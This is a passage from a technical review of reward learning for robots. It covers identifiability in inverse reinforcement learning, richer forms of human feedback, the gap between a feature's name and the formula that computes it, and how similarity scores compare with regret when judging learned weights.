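A drawback of the method is that it invents many trajectories that could never happen. Some invented trajectories are merely unusual, such as a robot passing close to an empty chair while staying well away from its owner, and people can probably judge those. Others are contradictory. If someone applied the method to the taxi features and drew every count independently, a route could total ten miles when measured by road type but four when measured by number of lanes. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people can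 reason sensibly about impossible trajectories, and they didn't test any people. Their answers came from formulas and a language model. The model might well output a preference between two contradictory routes, and the algorithm would then fit weights to it.

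## Can more environments or richer answers pin the weights down?

Inventing trajectories separates features on paper. A designer can also separate them in the world, by recording the same person somewhere else.

Suppose a demonstrator always takes B in the original corridor, so their trade-off ratio lies between 2/3 and 6. The designer then records them in a second corridor, where the wide detour takes 14 seconds instead of 18 and everything else is the same. There, B is at least as good as C if

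−12w₁ − w₂ ≥ −14w₁, which simplifies to w₂ ≤ 2w₁.

If the person takes B again, their ratio is between 2/3 and 2. If they switch to C, it is between 2 and 6. Either way, one recording in the new corridor removes at least a quarter of the range.

A wide detour of 12 + r seconds puts the boundary between B and C at a ratio of r, so the designer can keep halving the range. Ten corridors chosen this way would leave a range about 0.005 wide if the person makes no mistakes. As with Shi and Knox's questions, an early mistake would permanently confine the search to the wrong half.

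A different corridor doesn't always help. If the wide detour takes 20 seconds, the boundary is at 8, and anyone who took B in the first corridor will take it again. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves in general that what can be learned from an environment depends on the feature differences between the trajectories possible in it. In one example, two grids have the same features but different layouts. A reward taught in the first grid works in both, while one taught only in the second can fail in the first.

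### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far this approach can go. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that two rewards are equivalent only when one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. No experiment can distinguish such rewards, but they regard the difference as a choice of units. Any other ambiguity comes from the choice of environment, and a designer can reduce it.

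If the designer can build any environment at all, O(log(d/ε)) of them are enough to find the rewards of d states to within ε, on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The proof has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states by knockout. The designer pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in a state or move to its partner, which shows which of the two they prefer. One environment can hold d/2 pairs, so each round halves the list of candidates.
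2. Place every other state between those two. In each state, the person chooses between staying put and a gamble on the best or the worst state, as in Brown and colleagues' later two-environment test. The next environment adjusts the odds, for all states at once.

For 100 states and an error of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. The designer must see the person's complete policy in each one. A reward of zero in every state still fits any behaviour, so the guarantee covers only people who prefer some states to others.

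Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control over the world. For a fixed list of environments, they propose a greedy rule. It picks the environment whose least informative outcome removes the most volume from the set of possible rewards. If the best strategy removes a certain volume with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume with n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the starting volume.

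They tested the rule on a simulated agent in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they found left an error of more than 5 in some cell. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. Changing the walls helps for the same reason that changing the detour length helps in the corridor. If the agent walks four steps to a small prize when the large one is eleven steps away, its choice limits the ratio between their values.

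### What a noisy person reveals

An inconsistent person gives away more than a perfect one, because the frequency of each choice shows how close the options are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains unknown when the learner has the exact probability π(a|s) of every action in every state. They assume that the person follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known β. The rewards that fit are then

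r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state),

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the data supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing ones are the values of v.

The probabilities show how much better one action is than another once everything that follows is counted, so the learner cannot tell a reward now from a reward later. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar and stresses that it holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to general state and action spaces.

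Maximum entropy nevertheless found a single pair of weights from one corridor, because a reward with two features has only two unknowns and cannot express most of the alternative reward functions. Whether a longer list of features can express them depends on which features it includes.

For example, a robot might be either near a person or away from them, and at each step either stay or switch. The designer names three features: steps spent near the person, moves away and moves towards. If the person's true weights are (−1, 0, 0), they dislike closeness and nothing else. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the weights (0, 9, −9) predict the same behaviour. They subtract 9 for each move towards the person, which equals the total discounted penalty for staying near forever afterwards, and add 9 for each move away. A designer who read these weights would wrongly conclude that the person doesn't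 mind closeness.

Cao and colleagues prove that a second expert with the same reward can remove this freedom, up to a constant, if their discount factor or their environment is different enough. The original condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation, and gave a version for linear rewards. For each environment, state and action, there is one equation:

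w · φ(s, a) − v(s) + γ × (average of v over the next state) = (1/β) log π(a|s).

Each of the two environments has its own v, so with d independent features there are 2n + d unknowns. The rank of the coefficient matrix gives the number of independent equations. If no combination of the features is constant, the weights are exactly determined when the rank is 2n + d. If some combination is constant, the rank can be at most 2n + d − 1, which determines the reward only up to an additive constant.

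The robot above has two states and three features, so the required rank is 7. Observing the same environment twice gives a rank of only 6. If, in a second environment, the person follows the robot half the time when it tries to move away, the rank rises to 7 and the two weight vectors no longer produce the same behaviour. With (−1, 0, 0) the robot keeps its distance, but with (0, 9, −9) it approaches the person, because it loses 9 once and then gains 9 for every attempt to get away, successful or not.

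A second expert with a discount factor of 0.5 in the original environment would also pass the test. An expert with 0.89 would pass too, but the equations that settle the question would then differ by only about 0.01, so errors in the measured probabilities would grow roughly a hundredfold. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms. A designer should check how close the expert comes to failing the test, as well as whether it passes.

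Shortening the list of features can work better than adding experts. If the designer counts all moves together instead of separating the two directions, one noisy person in one environment is enough to determine both weights. Rolland and colleagues give a larger example with a 400-state model of a firm's investment. Productivity in this model changes regardless of what the firm does, and they prove that no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward in such a model. With two environments, the rank was 552, but 799 was needed. When they restricted the reward to three named features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the rank was 803, exactly the number required.

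A robot may not need full identification. In a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward, but the reward they learned from four experts with different wind patterns also produced the optimal policy under other patterns. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the use of several environments to games, where the learner's own strategy changes the environment the other player faces.

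### Which leftovers do harm

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorts this out for unrestricted rewards and unlimited data:

| Intended use | Learned from an optimal person | Learned from a noisy person |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same environment | Safe | Safe |
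| Rank all policies in the same environment | Usually not possible | Safe |
| Use in an environment with other dynamics | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Use with another discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The last two rows hold even if the change is tiny. In the near-and-away example, weights of (9, 90, −90) also fit the behaviour of the person who only dislikes closeness. A robot with these weights stays away when its discount factor is 0.9. At 0.99 it approaches and never leaves, because 9 per step eventually outweighs the penalty of 90 for entering. Larger weights would cause the same reversal with a smaller change in the discount factor.

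The table assumes that the learner has the right model of how the person chooses. Skalse also asks what happens if that model is slightly wrong. If the learner only needs the best policy, the Boltzmann model works as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. If the learner needs the correct ranking of all policies, the model still works with a wrong β, but not with any other mistake. A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can be far worse. Skalse measures the error on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for opposite rewards. He proves that no mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics is small enough to guarantee an error below 0.5.

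Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the learned reward. In the original corridor with β = 1, a person with weights (0.01, 0.01) takes A 33.7% of the time, B 34.0% and C 32.3%. Someone with weights (−0.01, −0.01), who wants the opposite, takes A 33.0% of the time, B 32.7% and C 34.3%. A few hundred recordings would not be enough to tell these people apart reliably.

These are worst cases, and a designer can rule some of them out. Skalse notes that the reversal happens only near the zero reward, so a minimum size for the reward would avoid it. Restricting the possible rewards never makes the ambiguity worse and sometimes makes a modelling error harmless. For example, in one contrived task, all the reward arrives on the second step, so a wrong discount factor only rescales it. A short list of features with limits on the weights is one such restriction, but as the weights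 on moving towards and away show, naming the features isn't enough alone.

### Asking why

Building corridors is expensive, and a person who is already comparing two trajectories could simply say more. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for your preference? They model the answer as

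P(feature i) proportional to exp(β_f × wᵢ × |difference in feature i|),

where β_f is a separate rationality coefficient for these answers. As written, the formula suits positive weights, since it makes a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer.

This question is most useful when the choice is obvious. Suppose the alternative to B is a path that takes 14 seconds and spends 2 of them near the bystander. B is better on both features, so anyone with positive weights should prefer it, and we learn almost nothing from the choice. The answer to the question is still informative, because the paths differ by two seconds of travel and one second of closeness. A reliable person will name closeness if their ratio is above 2 and travel time if it is below 2. With β_f = 1, someone with weights (1, 1) names travel time 73% of the time, and someone with weights (1, 5) names closeness 95% of the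 time.

When the person compares A with B, the second question adds nothing, because each trajectory is better on one feature and the deciding feature must be the one on which the chosen trajectory is better. With three or more features, the second question usually does add information.

In simulated driving with seven features, the combined questions brought the learner closer to the true weights than the same number of comparisons alone, and reduced regret. Basu and colleagues then asked ten people to answer 20 queries of each type. In new situations, the participants chose the driving learned from the combined queries 74% of the time. But each combined query contains two questions, so 40 plain comparisons might have been a fairer baseline.

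Surprisingly, people's estimated β for the comparisons in the pilot study was 5.65 when a feature question followed and 1.6 when it didn't. Basu and colleagues suggest this is because their method picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. Letting simulated people skip feature questions they were unsure about also helped, but the learner did much worse when it accounted for possible skips when choosing its questions.

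### Asking how much

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice between two trajectories with a slider that runs from −1 to 1. In its model, a person who answers without noise sets the slider to the difference in reward between the two trajectories, divided by αG. G is the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of G at which the person pushes the slider all the way to one end.

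Any answer short of the ends gives an equation, where a choice gives only a halfspace. For a person with weights (1, 1) and α = 1, the largest gap in the corridor is the 5 units between B and C. They would place the slider at 0.2 towards B when comparing it with A, and at 0.8 towards A when comparing it with C:

3w₂ − 2w₁ = 0.2G
8w₁ − 4w₂ = 0.8G

The second difference is four times the first, so the ratio must be exactly 1. The corresponding choices, B over A and A over C, would only place the ratio between 2/3 and 2. If α is 0.5, the second answer reaches the end of the slider and gives only an inequality.

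People place real sliders less precisely than this. Wilde and colleagues estimated from pilot trials that placements have a standard deviation of 0.35. An error of that size in the first answer would change the calculated ratio to 1.30 or 0.22, depending on its direction, so their learner treats each answer as evidence about the weights and keeps a probability distribution over them.

They compared the slider with a three-way choice that included a neutral answer, in a simulated driving task with ten features and less noise. After 20 queries chosen by information gain, the cosine similarity to the true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the choice. With random queries, it was 0.75 and 0.64. In two further studies, 18 and 14 people taught a robot arm to serve a drink. Ten slider answers predicted further slider answers significantly better than ten choices did, but people did not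 rate the resulting behaviour significantly higher and found the slider slightly harder to use.

### What no amount of data settles

Even a perfect slider cannot reveal the overall size of the weights, because doubling them also doubles G and leaves the slider where it was. Noisy choices still reveal only the product of β and the weights, so Cao and colleagues assume that β is known.

A feature's weight also stays unknown if the feature never varies between the options. Suppose the designer adds the brightness of the corridor as a third feature. Some corridors are bright and others dim, but every route through a given corridor has the same brightness. Demonstrations in a thousand corridors would not reveal the weight on brightness, because the people in them never had a choice about it. They would not name brightness as a reason for preferring one route to another, and it would not affect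 where they set the slider.

A preference query could still settle the weight on brightness by showing the same detour in a bright corridor and in a dim one. Until someone asks that question, the weight comes from a penalty or a starting belief. It doesn't affect the robot's driving as long as somebody else chooses the corridor.

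## Does a feature measure what its name says?

Even if the data determine a weight exactly, the weight applies to a number that code computes, and the feature's name is only the designer's label for that number. In the corridor, "closeness" counts the seconds the robot spends within 1 m of the person, so a robot can score well on it and still crowd someone.

Suppose the robot can also take a path F, which lasts 12 seconds, eight of them spent moving slowly around the bystander at a distance of 1.01 m. Its feature totals are (−12, 0). F is as fast as B and faster than C, and its closeness is zero, so it beats both for all positive weights. A beats F only if the trade-off ratio is below 1/2. A designer who sees the robot loitering might raise the weight on closeness from 1 to 100, but F's reward would still be −12. If the designer extended the limit to 2 m, the robot would loiter at 2.01 m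 instead.

### Names and formulas

Many published features don't measure exactly what their names say. Four of the rows below come from the same driving simulator, where v is the car's speed, the set speed is 1, and the lane centres are 0.17 units apart. Δx is the distance between two cars across the road, and Δy is the distance between them along it.

| Name | What the code computes | Gap | Source |
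|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Whether the nearest car in the same lane is at distance 0, to the nearest car length | Partial coverage | Abbeel and Ng |
| Collision avoidance | −exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)) | Wrong quantity | Katz and colleagues |
| Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk | Wrong quantity | Shi and Knox |
| Keeping speed | Average of (v − 1)² | Sign | Bıyık |
| Staying in lane | Average of exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre | Saturation | Bıyık |
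| Final lane | 1 if the car ends within 0.08 of that lane's centre, otherwise 0 | Threshold | Bıyık |
| Distance to the human | Horizontal distance from the end of the arm, added up over the trajectory | Partial coverage, summing | Merker and colleagues |

Abbeel and Ng's feature covers only part of what a driver would call a collision. It checks only for cars in the current lane, so sideswiping a car in the next lane doesn't count. It also rounds the distance between cars, and the paper doesn't specify how that distance is measured. If it runs from bumper to bumper, a near miss of less than half a car length counts as a collision. If it runs from centre to centre, two cars that overlap by less than half their length don't count.

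The feature also measures time spent in collision, not the number of crashes. The simulator takes ten readings a second, and the "nasty" driver was in collision for 140 of 1,200 readings. If cars pass through one another in the simulator, as the fixed driving speed suggests, hitting a 5 m car would add 25 readings when the driver is going 2 m/s faster than it, but only five at 10 m/s faster. Gentler collisions would therefore count more, and the 140 readings could come from about six slow collisions or 28 fast ones.

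The "collision avoidance" feature measures how close two cars are, not whether they have collided, and its value changes smoothly as they touch and overlap. The value is −1 at full overlap, −0.82 when the robot is level with a car in the next lane, as in any overtaking manoeuvre, and −0.45 when the car is two lanes away. A large weight on this feature would therefore discourage overtaking as well as crashing, though a designer might read it only as a strong preference for not crashing. Katz and colleagues say they designed the formula for a car with an aspect ratio of 7/3, but because the formula squares the distances, the zone it creates around the car is only about 1.5 times as long as it is wide.

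Shi and Knox list peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as a measure for the objective of minimising collisions. A violent crash produces a high peak, but so does the emergency braking that prevents one. A robot that brushes past a pedestrian at a steady speed produces almost no peak. A heavy enough penalty on peak acceleration would give a car a reason to brake less hard in an emergency. Shi and Knox offer the list only as an example and warn that a robot may be able to game such measures.

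Their method also lets the designer drop a variable from the list, to save on measurement, if the list already covers all of its causes. If a designer decided that speed and following distance together cause collisions, the final reward might contain only those two. The weight on speed would then partly reflect a concern about collisions, even though the reward would have no feature with that name.

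### The same name with different formulas

"Speed" has at least three meanings in work on driving preferences, so the sign of its weight doesn't by itself show what the driver wants. In Bıyık's formula, a positive weight means the driver likes to depart from the set speed. Katz and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the same expression, so a positive weight means the driver likes to keep to the set speed. For Basu and colleagues, the feature increases with the car's speed, so a positive weight means the driver likes to go fast. Bıyık and Sadigh describe their feature only in words, as "speed" in one place and "having high speed" in another.

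The two versions based on a set speed also do not distinguish between driving too slowly and driving too fast. If the set speed is 1, cars at 0.7 and 1.3 get the same value because both are off by 0.3, although the first is holding up traffic and the second is speeding.

The lane-keeping feature has a similar problem. Katz and colleagues give its formula as exp(d²), without a minus sign, so its value rises as the car moves away from the lane centre. This is probably a misprint, because they intend higher values to be better and allow no negative weights. The same error in the code could go unnoticed, because its effect on the road would be so small.

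Even with the minus sign restored, the value of exp(−d²) barely changes across a lane. It is 1 in the middle of a lane and 0.993 on the line between two lanes, 0.085 from either centre. Bıyık's version, with its constant of 30, falls to 0.81 there. To penalise straddling the line equally, the first formula would need a weight about 27 times as large as the second.

People's preferences sometimes depend on a distinction that a feature's formula leaves out. Bıyık and Sadigh asked people to compare throws of a ball towards two baskets, one red and one green. Some people preferred the green basket and some the red, but the basket feature measures only the distance to the closer basket. The learned rewards still reflected which basket people preferred, so that preference must have affected the weights on the other features: how far the ball travels, how high it goes and how often it flips. A designer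 might conclude from those weights that someone likes long throws, when that person just prefers the further basket.

### How far closeness reaches

A designer could fix the jump at 1 m by replacing it with a penalty that fades smoothly with distance. A common choice, in the style of the driving features above, is exp(−c d²) for each second spent at a distance of d metres. The penalty is 1 at zero distance, and the constant c sets how quickly it fades.

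Suppose the corridor robot has weights of (1, 1) and spends four seconds passing the person. It can pass at 0.5 m without losing time, and each further half metre adds one second of travel, up to a distance of 2 m. With c = 1, passing at 0.5 m costs 4 × 0.78 = 3.1. Passing at 1.5 m costs 2 + 4 × 0.11 = 2.4, which is the lowest total. The weights are the same in every row of this table:

| c | Penalty per second at 0.5 m | At 1 m | At 1.5 m | At 2 m | Penalty is under 1% beyond | Robot passes at |
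|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 3.9 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.1 m | 1.5 m |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.2 m | 1 m |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m |

The robot passes closest to the person in the first and last rows. In the first row (c = 0.3), the penalty is still high at 2 m, so moving away reduces it too little to justify the delay. Doubling the weight on closeness sends the robot out to 2 m. In the last row (c = 10), the penalty has almost vanished by 0.5 m, so moving farther away gains almost nothing, and even tripling the weight doesn't change the robot's distance.

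The penalty falls below 1% of its maximum at a distance of √(4.6/c), so dividing c by four doubles this distance. The weight has much less influence on how far the penalty reaches. With c = 1, raising the weight from 1 to 10 increases the distance at which the penalty drops to 0.01 per second from 2.15 m to 2.63 m. A designer who wants the robot to keep a greater distance should consider c first, but c doesn't appear in the weight vector.

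Squaring the distance also makes the penalty almost flat when the distance is near zero. With c = 1, moving from contact to 10 cm away reduces the penalty by only 1%. For a robot arm reaching past an obstacle, Bıyık instead uses exp(−d), which falls by almost 10% over the first tenth of a unit.

The lane-keeping feature saturates in the same way. With a constant of 30, it is below 1% of its maximum once the car is more than 0.39 (about 2.3 lane widths) from the nearest lane centre. A car ten lane widths off the road gets almost no reward from this feature for steering halfway back.

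### Totals, averages and worst moments

A formula that works well at each instant can still give odd results over a whole trajectory. Bıyık averages the closeness of two cars over time. A car that drives level with another in the next lane for the whole trip has an average closeness of 0.82. A car that overlaps with another for a tenth of the trip and is far away for the rest has an average of about 0.10. If closeness has a negative weight and everything else is equal, the trajectory with the crash gets the higher reward.

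Merker and colleagues add up the robot arm's distance to the person over 21 points along its path. Suppose one path stays 60 cm away throughout, for a total of 12.6 m. Another comes within 5 cm at one point and stays 80 cm away at the other twenty, for a total of 16.05 m. A robot rewarded for a larger total chooses the second path. Most people would probably choose the first, at least if the robot is carrying hot coffee.

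Opposite deviations can also cancel out in an average. In a longer list of driving features, Bıyık describes "driving straight" as the car's mean heading. A car that weaves equally to the left and right has the same mean heading as one that drives straight.

The designer can use the worst moment instead, but then crowding someone for a minute counts the same as crowding them for a second. The choice also affects which of two rides counts as smoother. Suppose one ride has a jerk of 1 m/s³, in alternating directions, for ten seconds, and another has a jerk of 3 m/s³ for one second. The first ride counts as smoother if the designer uses peak jerk, but the second does if the designer squares the jerk and adds it up over time, because the first then scores 10 and the second 9.

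Peaks are also harder to use in planning, because the usual methods add up a reward for each state. A peak can't be written as such a sum unless the state includes the highest value so far.

A formula can easily use a minimum where it needs a maximum, or the reverse. Bıyık's longer list includes a feature described as the minimum distance to the other car, but its formula appears to take the minimum of a closeness score, which is lowest when the cars are furthest apart. If the code follows the formula, the feature measures closeness when the cars are furthest apart instead of when they are nearest.

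### What people hear

Learning methods that name features to people add another difficulty, because people respond to the name but the algorithm updates the weight on the formula. In some rounds of their user study, Merker and colleagues told participants that the robot was uncertain about "distance to the human" and asked them to focus on it. The participants then watched simulations of an arm carrying a mug. The code measures only horizontal distance, so a mug 60 cm directly above someone's hand counts as closer than a mug level with the hand and 20 cm to one side. Someone judging by eye might well disagree, and the algorithm would treat their answer as information about horizontal distance.

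Merker and colleagues could not have detected this problem in their study, because they scored the learned weights against true weights on the same features. This made horizontal distance the feature's correct meaning by definition.

A similar gap appeared in tests of the learned behaviour on a real arm carrying a knife in a kitchen. The stove feature measures the distance to the centre of the cooktop, which the paper calls "only a loose proxy" for how close the gripper looks to the stove. If the cooktop is 60 cm wide, the measured distance for a gripper at its edge is still 30 cm. When the robot had learned poorly about the stove, the methods differed more in their scores than in the robot's visible movements.

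Basu and colleagues ask people which feature was most responsible for a preference, but people may understand a feature's name differently from what its formula measures. If someone answers "distance to other cars" because one car cut in front of another, the algorithm raises the weight on a formula that might not distinguish between front and back.

### Tuning by hand

A designer also has to choose constants such as 30, 7 and 3. Katz and colleagues write that preference learning on varied tasks requires "complex, hand-tuned, nonlinear feature functions". In their work on Gaussian processes, Bıyık and colleagues say that linear rewards need "very careful feature design", and that their method avoids the fine-tuning of feature parameters reported in earlier work. If a designer adjusts the constants until the robot behaves well, some decisions about what matters are contained in the constants,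 and someone who reads only the weights won't see them.

Bıyık and colleagues also show that an accurate name isn't enough. In their version of mini-golf, a robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Both names are accurate, but a linear reward over them can only favour the fastest or slowest shots and the angles furthest to the left or right, so it can't favour a target in the middle. Ten people scored eight targets and answered 15 questions for each of two methods, a linear reward and a Gaussian process. On separate test questions, the linear reward predicted 62% of their choices and the Gaussian process 74%. On a nine-point scale, people gave the resulting shots an average rating of 3.4 for the linear reward and 6.9 for the Gaussian process.

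Katz and colleagues added a neural-network feature to their hand-coded list, which gives a rough idea of what the list had missed. The new feature improved predictions for 14 of 15 people, by 2% to 21%. For one person they examined closely, it peaked sharply when the car pointed straight ahead, and fell near the other car and off the road. The list already had features named for all of these things, so their formulas evidently captured them only in part. When the researchers gave the network information about whether the gap between the cars was growing, it also learned that this person would rather be ahead of the other car than behind it. The hand-coded formula can't represent this preference because it squares Δy, which makes the two positions equivalent.

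### Publishing the formulas and checking them

A defender of named features could reasonably reply that a name is only shorthand, and does no harm if the designer publishes the feature's code, range and units with it. Bıyık's appendix gives the formulas and constants for the driving task, so a reader can calculate that a car in the next lane scores 82% of a full overlap. Merker and colleagues state that their distances are horizontal. Readers could not check a reward this way if it consisted of a large neural network.

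Reading the formulas loses some of the convenience that made the list attractive, because eight names and their weights take a few seconds to read, while eight formulas with their constants can take an afternoon. The formulas also don't show which trajectories a robot will find to exploit them.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review by Knox and colleagues, points out that methods which learn only the weights do not solve the problem of choosing the features. It adds that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing what people want, and that nobody can write this down in full for driving. It says that trusting the results blindly is unacceptable in a safety-critical application, and suggests that its sanity checks for hand-written rewards could also partly evaluate learned ones.

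A designer can run several checks on the features before learning any weights:

- Plot each feature against the quantity in its name, over the range the robot will meet, and mark where the curve is flat or jumps. The closeness feature's jump at 1 m would be obvious.
- Move the robot slightly towards whatever the name describes and note whether the number goes up or down. This takes a minute and catches sign errors.
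- Write down pairs of trajectories that the name alone puts in a clear order, such as a brief crash and a long drive in the next lane, and see whether the code agrees.
- Have the robot optimise one feature at a time, then watch the result. Path F would probably turn up here.
- Halve and double each constant. If this changes the robot's behaviour more than halving or doubling the weights does, the constants belong in the same table as the weights.
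- Ask people to rate recorded trajectories for the named quality, without showing them the formula, and compare their ratings with the computed numbers.

Shi and Knox suggest remedies for some of the problems these checks might reveal. If nothing measurable matches an objective, the designer can break it into more concrete parts. If the robot can't observe the right quantity during training, the designer can use one of that quantity's causes instead. If the robot can game a measure, the designer can add others, so that doing well on all of them requires roughly the intended behaviour.

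In the corridor, a second feature that counts seconds within 2 m would give path F a penalty. But the two closeness features would often rise and fall together, so the data might not determine how to divide the weight between them.

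## Do weights close to the true ones give good behaviour?

Researchers need a way to check whether a learning method finds good weights, but nobody knows a real person's weights, so most experiments simulate the person. The researcher picks a weight vector, hides it from the learner and treats it as the truth. A program then answers the learner's questions as someone with those weights would, usually with some mistakes. *CRED* (2026), for example, simulates ten users, each with a different hidden vector, for one robot that carries coffee across a table and another that delivers food through a street network. Finally, the researcher compares the learned vector with the hidden one.

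### Four ways to score an estimate

The most common score for learned weights in robot learning is cosine similarity, which many papers call alignment. It is the dot product of the learned and true weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Squared error averages the squared differences between the entries of two weight vectors. For (1, 1) and (10, 10) it is as high as 81, although a robot behaves the same way under both, so it makes sense to scale the vectors to length 1 first. After scaling, squared error ranks estimates exactly as cosine similarity does.

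Regret measures behaviour as the difference between two total rewards under the true weights: the highest possible total and the total for the trajectory that is best under the learned weights. Prediction accuracy is the share of new preference queries on which the learned reward picks the same option as the person.

Here are two cases from the corridor:

| | True (1, 0.7), learned (1, 0.6) | True (1, 1), learned (1, 5) |
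|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 0.83 |
| Cosine similarity with travel time in minutes | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Squared error at length 1 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Correct predictions for the three possible pairs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Person wants / robot takes | B / A | B / B |
| Regret | 0.1 | 0 |

The robot takes the wrong path under the estimate with almost perfect cosine similarity to the true weights, even though a much less similar estimate leads it down the right one. The wrong path is only slightly worse here, because the boundary between A and B lies between the true weights and the close estimate, and people whose weights are near that boundary hardly care which path the robot takes.

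The similarity in the second row depends on the units. If the designer records travel time in minutes, the similarity between (1, 1) and (1, 5) rises from 0.83 to 0.998, although neither the people nor the robot has changed.

A similarity of 0.8 can also be close to what a learner would score without any information about the person. With two features and no negative weights, always returning (1, 1) scores at least 0.71. With many features and weights drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, two unrelated vectors have a similarity of about 0.75.

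### Equal similarity, unequal reward

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examined how well these scores reflect a robot's behaviour. They began with a robot that drives like a car at constant speed and can choose how tightly it turns. Its two features are minus the length of the path and minus the total squared jerk, a measure of discomfort. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and both estimates have a similarity of 0.98 to them:

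| Estimate | Task 1: reward | Task 1: regret | Task 2: reward | Task 2: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

In the first task, the estimate (0.4, 0.6) gives 98% of the best reward and (0.6, 0.4) gives 92%. The rewards are negative, so each percentage is the best total divided by the estimate's total. In the second task, which differs only in where the robot has to go, (0.6, 0.4) gives the higher reward.

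Wilde and Alonso-Mora also proved two worst-case theorems. The first is that whenever similarity is below 1, however slightly, there is no limit to how much reward the robot can lose. The second is that however close the robot's relative reward (the share of the best reward that it earns) is to 1 in a training task, there are test tasks in which it can be arbitrarily close to 0.

The corridor illustrates the theorem about similarity. If the corridor were 10,000 times as long, with every time multiplied by 10,000, a person with weights (1, 0.7) would lose 1,000 units of reward, instead of 0.1, by using a robot with weights (1, 0.6). The similarity would still be 0.998. But the loss would also still be less than 1% of the total, so the theorem is less alarming than it first appears.

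A designer who knows how much the features can vary can set a limit. Write w\* for the true weights, w′ for the learned ones, φ\* for the features of the trajectory the person wants and φ′ for those of the one the robot takes. The robot's trajectory is at least as good as the person's under w′, so

regret = w\* · (φ\* − φ′) ≤ (w\* − w′) · (φ\* − φ′).

The regret is therefore at most the sum, over the features, of the error in each weight times the difference in that feature. For the first pair in the original corridor, this limit is 0.3 and the actual regret is 0.1. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which models a person's decisions as a weighted sum of priorities, scales every priority so that no two decision rules differ by more than 1 on it. If features are scaled this way, the regret cannot exceed the sum of the absolute errors in the weights.

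Trade-off ratios give a limit on the robot's total cost that does not depend on the features' units. Suppose every feature is a cost, as both are in the corridor, and no weight is zero. If every learned trade-off ratio is within a factor r of the true one, the robot's total cost is at most r times the lowest possible, in any environment. For (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.7), r is 7/6, so the robot's cost is at most 17% above the lowest possible. For (1, 1) and (1, 5), r is 5, so the limit is five times the lowest possible cost. A good result in one training task doesn't limit r, since a weight that made no difference there could be wrong by any factor.

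### Three robot problems

Wilde and Alonso-Mora then tested how common these failures are. For each experiment, they drew 100 weight vectors at random, with every weight between 0 and 1, and picked some as the true weights of simulated users. Each of the 100 vectors then served as an estimate. They repeated this 40 times, for 1,000 combinations of user and task per robot problem. The table gives average correlations, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

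| Robot problem | Features | Similarity and relative reward | Relative reward in training and in test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-like robot near people | 3 | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Driving on a road | 4 | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Arm serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

On average, the similarity between the estimated and true weights only weakly predicts how much reward the robot will earn, and for some users and tasks the robot tends to earn less with closer weights. In some tasks, the robot earned close to the best reward with nearly every estimate whose similarity was above 0.5, while in others it still earned far less than the best reward with estimates whose similarity was about 0.95.

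These estimates were random vectors rather than the output of a learning algorithm, so the correlations are limited evidence about published methods. Most random vectors are far from the true weights, whereas a learner's final estimates are usually close to them. A learner's errors also depend on the queries it uses. Maximum-regret queries, for example, can leave a weight uncertain if it doesn't affect the robot's path, which lowers the similarity to the true weights without making the robot's behaviour worse.

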